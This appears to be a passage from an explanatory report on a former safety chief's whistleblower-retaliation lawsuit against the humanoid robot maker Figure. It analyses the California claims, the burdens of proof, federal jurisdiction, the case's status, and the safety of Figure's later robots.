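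The short gap between the late-August warnings and the dismissal supports Gruendel's account, but managers might have decided to remove him before they read those warnings, which would be consistent with his loss of authority in mid-August. A decision that early would not necessarily help Figure, because he had already sent the messages that followed the July test. The most useful documents would be the first emails or notes in which anyone at Figure proposed dismissing him, since they would show the date and perhaps the reason. The exact wording of the "change in business direction" is easy to establish if Figure put it in a letter, but if the vice president only said it aloud, it depends on what he and Gruendel remember.

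## The lawsuit, Figure's denial and the case up to December 2026

Gruendel sued eleven weeks after Figure dismissed him. According to DDG, he is seeking lost wages and benefits, compensation for the harm to his reputation and career, statutory penalties, punitive damages, lawyers' fees and interest. Notebookcheck reports that he has also asked for a jury.

### The three claims

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a breach of a statute or regulation. The report can go to a manager who could investigate or fix the problem, rather than to the government, so Adcock and Edelberg were suitable recipients for Gruendel's messages. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that the law also protects reports of things the recipient already knows, so it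 would not help Figure if both men already knew of the danger.

Figure has more room to argue about what the messages contained. It is not illegal to build a robot that can fracture a skull, or to exceed a limit in ISO/TS 15066, a voluntary specification. The messages quoted in the press warn of injury and mention no law, but an employee doesn't have to cite one. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor had told his superiors that the evidence in a murder case was too weak to continue. A California appeal court let his claim proceed even though he had never told them that continuing would be unlawful.

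Two duties under California law fit Gruendel's allegations well. Employers must provide a safe workplace, and a state regulation requires them to have a written injury prevention programme, with procedures for finding hazards, investigating injuries and letting staff report dangers without fear. He says Figure had no formal safety procedures when he arrived and that employees later stood unprotected beside F.02. His warnings about future customers are legally weaker, since Figure had not sold robots to households and no law limited how hard a humanoid could hit someone. His warning that the change to the investors' plan "could be interpreted as fraudulent" relates to securities law, though Figure could reply that he was predicting how the change might look, not reporting fraud.

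Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also forbids retaliation. DDG describes it, somewhat imprecisely, as protecting internal complaints about working conditions. Most of the section concerns wage complaints and other rights that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces, but it also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects. Its main advantage for Gruendel is a presumption of retaliation when the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected conduct.

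The claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy comes from court decisions. Gruendel must show that Figure fired him for a reason that violates a fundamental policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation. The closest precedent is probably *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), in which an aircraft parts inspector said his employer fired him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim because federal regulations governed the safety of those parts. Humanoid robots have no such regulations, so Gruendel would have to rely mainly on workplace safety law for this claim too.

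The statutory penalties are at most $10,000 for each violation. Gruendel's lost pay could be worth much more, depending on how soon he found comparable work. He may also have lost stock options. Start-ups commonly grant options that begin to vest after a year, and Figure dismissed him five weeks before his first anniversary. Press accounts don't mention whether he had any options, but if he did, they could be the largest part of his loss at a $39 billion valuation. For punitive damages, he would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and would have to tie that conduct to someone senior enough to set company policy.

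### Whether a safety chief's ordinary reports count

Figure might argue that Gruendel was only doing his job, since it hired him to report dangers. That argument had some force in whistleblower cases until 2014, when section 1102.5 began to expressly protect disclosures whether or not they are part of the employee's duties.

The section does not protect everything a safety chief writes. A proposal for a better sensor is ordinary engineering advice unless he reasonably believes the company is breaking the law without it. The section also does not stop Figure from dismissing a safety chief for doing the job badly. Gruendel's warnings were part of his job, which makes the case harder for both sides because a complaint about his work may really be about the warnings.

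### The order of proof

Section 1102.6 sets out what each side must prove in the claim under section 1102.5. Gruendel must first show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to his dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. Figure must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This means showing that its claim is highly probable, which is much harder than showing that it is more likely than not.

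The California Supreme Court confirmed this order in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his manager had told him to have slow-selling paint mixed to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from the shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance, and his sales had been poor. A federal trial judge ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that its explanation was a pretext (a stated reason that hides the real one). The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test because an employee can win under section 1102.6 even if the employer's stated reason was genuine.

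If a jury finds that Figure dismissed Gruendel partly because of real doubts about his work and partly because of his August warnings, he wins the claim under section 1102.5 unless Figure shows it is highly probable that it would have dismissed him without the warnings.

Courts have generally handled the other two claims with an older test, from the US Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee makes an initial case, the employer offers evidence of a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext.

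| Claim | What Gruendel must show about the cause | What Figure must do in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | His disclosures contributed to the dismissal | Prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed him anyway |
| Section 98.6 | Figure dismissed him because of them, which the law presumes within 90 days | Offer evidence of a lawful reason |
| Public policy | They were a substantial reason for the dismissal | Offer evidence of a lawful reason |

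The presumption in section 98.6 dates from 2024, and courts have had little time to settle how strong it is. If it only requires Figure to offer evidence of a lawful reason, a manager's testimony about poor performance could remove the presumption, and Gruendel would still have to prove his case. McCormack Law Firm writes in *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation* that suspicious timing shifts the burden to the employer. That overstates the protection section 1102.6 gives employees. Under that section, timing is evidence that the disclosure contributed to the firing, and Figure's heavier burden begins only once Gruendel has proved that it did. McCormack, which represents employees and has no part in the case, was writing for potential clients.

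### Applying the rules to the dates

The 90 days before Gruendel's dismissal on 2 September 2025 began on 4 June. The messages he sent after the July impact test and his fuller warnings in late August fall within that period. His objection to the change in the investors' plan does too, if Edelberg made the cuts in June or July. The first home roadmap, from early 2025, almost certainly falls outside it. Gruendel can still use the earlier events as background, for example to show that Adcock was losing patience with him.

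The timing of the dismissal will not help Gruendel if the person who decided on it did not know of his warnings, because they could then hardly have contributed to the decision. The vice president of growth delivered the news, while the messages described in the press went to Adcock and Edelberg. It seems unlikely that the vice president, unaware of the warnings, decided alone to dismiss the company's head of product safety, particularly if the vice president reported to Adcock. Gruendel could also succeed by showing that Adcock or Edelberg pushed for the dismissal and left someone else to carry it out.

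### Figure's denial and its two reasons

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court", as Gizmodo reported. The statement rejects his account as a whole and doesn't discuss the impact test, the refrigerator or the emergency stop. This is normal for a company facing a lawsuit, but it gives little indication of which allegations Figure would contest. A formal answer in court would be more useful, because federal rules require a defendant to admit or deny each allegation, or to state that it lacks the knowledge to do either.

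The July raise is an obvious problem for Figure. Five weeks before Figure dismissed Gruendel, citing poor performance, its vice president of growth had praised his "continued growth and impact". Performance can collapse that quickly, but there would normally be evidence of it, such as a missed deadline or an angry email.

The raise also gives Figure one of its better arguments. Gruendel had been pressing executives about safety for nearly ten months when the company gave him the raise in late July. Figure can reasonably argue that it would not have done so if it punished people for raising safety concerns. Its lawyers could add that a manager who had just rewarded an employee was unlikely to turn on him out of hostility. Courts sometimes accept that reasoning in discrimination cases, where the employee's age or race is the same at the time of the reward and the dismissal. It is weaker here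 because Gruendel sent his most serious warnings between the raise and the dismissal.

Figure's alleged switch in its reason for firing Gruendel, from a "change in business direction" in September to poor performance in November, helps him more clearly. Judges and juries often treat a shift between incompatible reasons as evidence of pretext. McCormack adds that employers who retaliate often give vague reasons, such as poor performance or restructuring.

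But managers often give a bland reason to spare someone's feelings or avoid an argument, and the two reasons may be compatible. Figure could say that its move into homes required a different kind of safety chief and that Gruendel had not adapted. It would then have to explain what the new direction required and when anyone told him he was falling short. Figure may also dispute that anyone gave the earlier reason, which so far comes only from his complaint.

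Gruendel doesn't need to prove pretext for his claim under section 1102.5. Figure's shifting explanation still matters to that claim because the company has to show it was highly probable that it would have dismissed him for other reasons, which is hard when it has given two different ones.

Good evidence of poor performance would be specific and predate the late-August warnings. It might include overdue risk assessments, errors in his tests, complaints from colleagues, or a written warning with targets he then missed. Figure could also show that it dismissed other managers with similar records. Criticism first recorded after he sued would carry much less weight. If Figure soon hired another head of product safety with the same duties, its explanation of a "change in business direction" would be hard to believe, though its claim of poor performance could still be credible.

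The content of the criticism may matter even more than its date. If an email from early August complained that Gruendel was slow, negative and always asking for written requirements, Figure would cite it as evidence of poor performance and Gruendel as evidence of retaliation. Such an email could hurt Figure as much as help it, because Section 1102.6 requires the company's reasons to be *independent* of the protected disclosures. A record of late or careless work would be much safer evidence for Figure.

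### Why the case is in federal court

All three claims arise under California law. Federal whistleblower laws were of little use to Gruendel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the federal workplace safety law does not let employees sue for retaliation themselves.

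A federal court can hear state-law claims when the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. This is probably why Gruendel could file in federal court. Figure is a citizen of California because its headquarters are there, so Gruendel would have had to be a citizen of another state when he filed. The press accounts don't mention where he lived.

Federal judges enforce this rule strictly. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same court sent a logistics supervisor's claims against Omnicell back to state court because he and a manager he also sued were both Californians. That may be one reason Gruendel sued only the company. If he lived outside California, adding a California executive would not have threatened federal jurisdiction, but it would have given Figure another set of lawyers and another citizenship to dispute. Many similar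 cases begin in state court. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which also relies on section 1102.5, was filed in state court in Santa Clara County.

The federal judge must still apply California's order of proof. But a verdict is somewhat harder for Gruendel to win in federal court, where a civil jury must normally be unanimous, than in a California state court, where nine of twelve jurors are enough.

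### The docket

No press account of the case gives its number or the judge's name, and none reports an answer from Figure, a counterclaim, a request for arbitration, a ruling, a settlement or a trial date. Kalil wrote soon after the filing that Figure had not yet responded. Under the ordinary deadlines, its response would have been due by about spring 2026, unless the parties agreed on more time.

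Public coverage cannot show whether the case is proceeding, has gone to private arbitration or has ended. The docket would answer most of this, but the Northern District of California's *Recently Filed Case Documents* page lists only the past seven days of filings. Older ones are on PACER, the federal courts' paid records system. In many employment cases, the parties are still exchanging documents and questioning witnesses a year after filing, which rarely makes the news.

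The latest coverage adds little. An October 2026 article on Figure's valuation, *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), recounted the lawsuit but gave no outcome. On 6 December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) stated that none of the claims had been tested at trial, which could be true whether the case was pending or settled.

Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, said at the outset that this might be among the first whistleblower cases about the safety of humanoid robots. His claim is plausible. Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) describes a later lawsuit against another humanoid maker, but that case began with concerns about missed payroll and a $4.6 million house, so it does not contradict him.

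### Figure's robots since the lawsuit

F.03, which Figure also calls Figure 03, replaced the robot Gruendel had tested. At its launch in October 2025, Figure said it was 9% lighter than F.02, with soft textiles over its body and foam where it might pinch someone. Padding spreads a blow and lengthens it, which lowers both the pressure and the peak force. The lower weight helps much less. If the arm is also 9% lighter, the spring formula gives only about 2.5% less force for a blow to the head at the same speed. Figure also said the new motors could move twice as fast, and doubling the speed doubles the force in the same formula. Whether F.03 hits more gently than F.02 therefore depends on its speed limits and padding, and press coverage up to December 2026 gives no impact measurements for it.

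Figure's staff now work around many more robots than in 2025. The company had built its 1,000th F.03 by early November 2026 and had finished designing its successor, Figure 04, according to *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Adcock said the same month that Figure had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 employees. Not all of the robots will be running at once, but the procedures that Gruendel says were missing, such as keeping people at a distance and recording near misses, matter more now than they did in 2025.

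In September 2026 Figure said that Helix 2.5, a later version of its AI model, had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had not trained. This is good evidence that the robot can do some chores in unfamiliar rooms, but poor evidence about safety, because the score counts only finished tasks. A robot can fail a task harmlessly by dropping a towel, or finish it after knocking into someone. Even if nobody was hurt in the 420 trials, the result would be statistically compatible with an injury rate as high as one in 140 trials, which is far too high for a machine that works in a house every day. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody independent has tested Figure's home demonstrations.

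Rodney Brooks, who co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has long been sceptical of humanoid robots, thinks they are far from safe enough for homes. He would not let one near his grandchildren, according to 周.

Adcock said in November that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he could not promise it. He said Figure would sell to consumers only once it had proven the robot safe and reliable. That is close to what Gruendel says he was asking for, and Figure can cite it as a sign that it takes the risk seriously. But it is weak evidence about the dismissal, because Adcock said it fourteen months afterward, when the lawsuit was already public. He did not specify what would count as proof or who would check it.

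Press coverage of the dispute mentions no action against Figure by federal or California workplace safety inspectors, or by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household products. Inspectors often act after a serious injury or a formal complaint, and the coverage mentions no injury or report by Gruendel to any agency.
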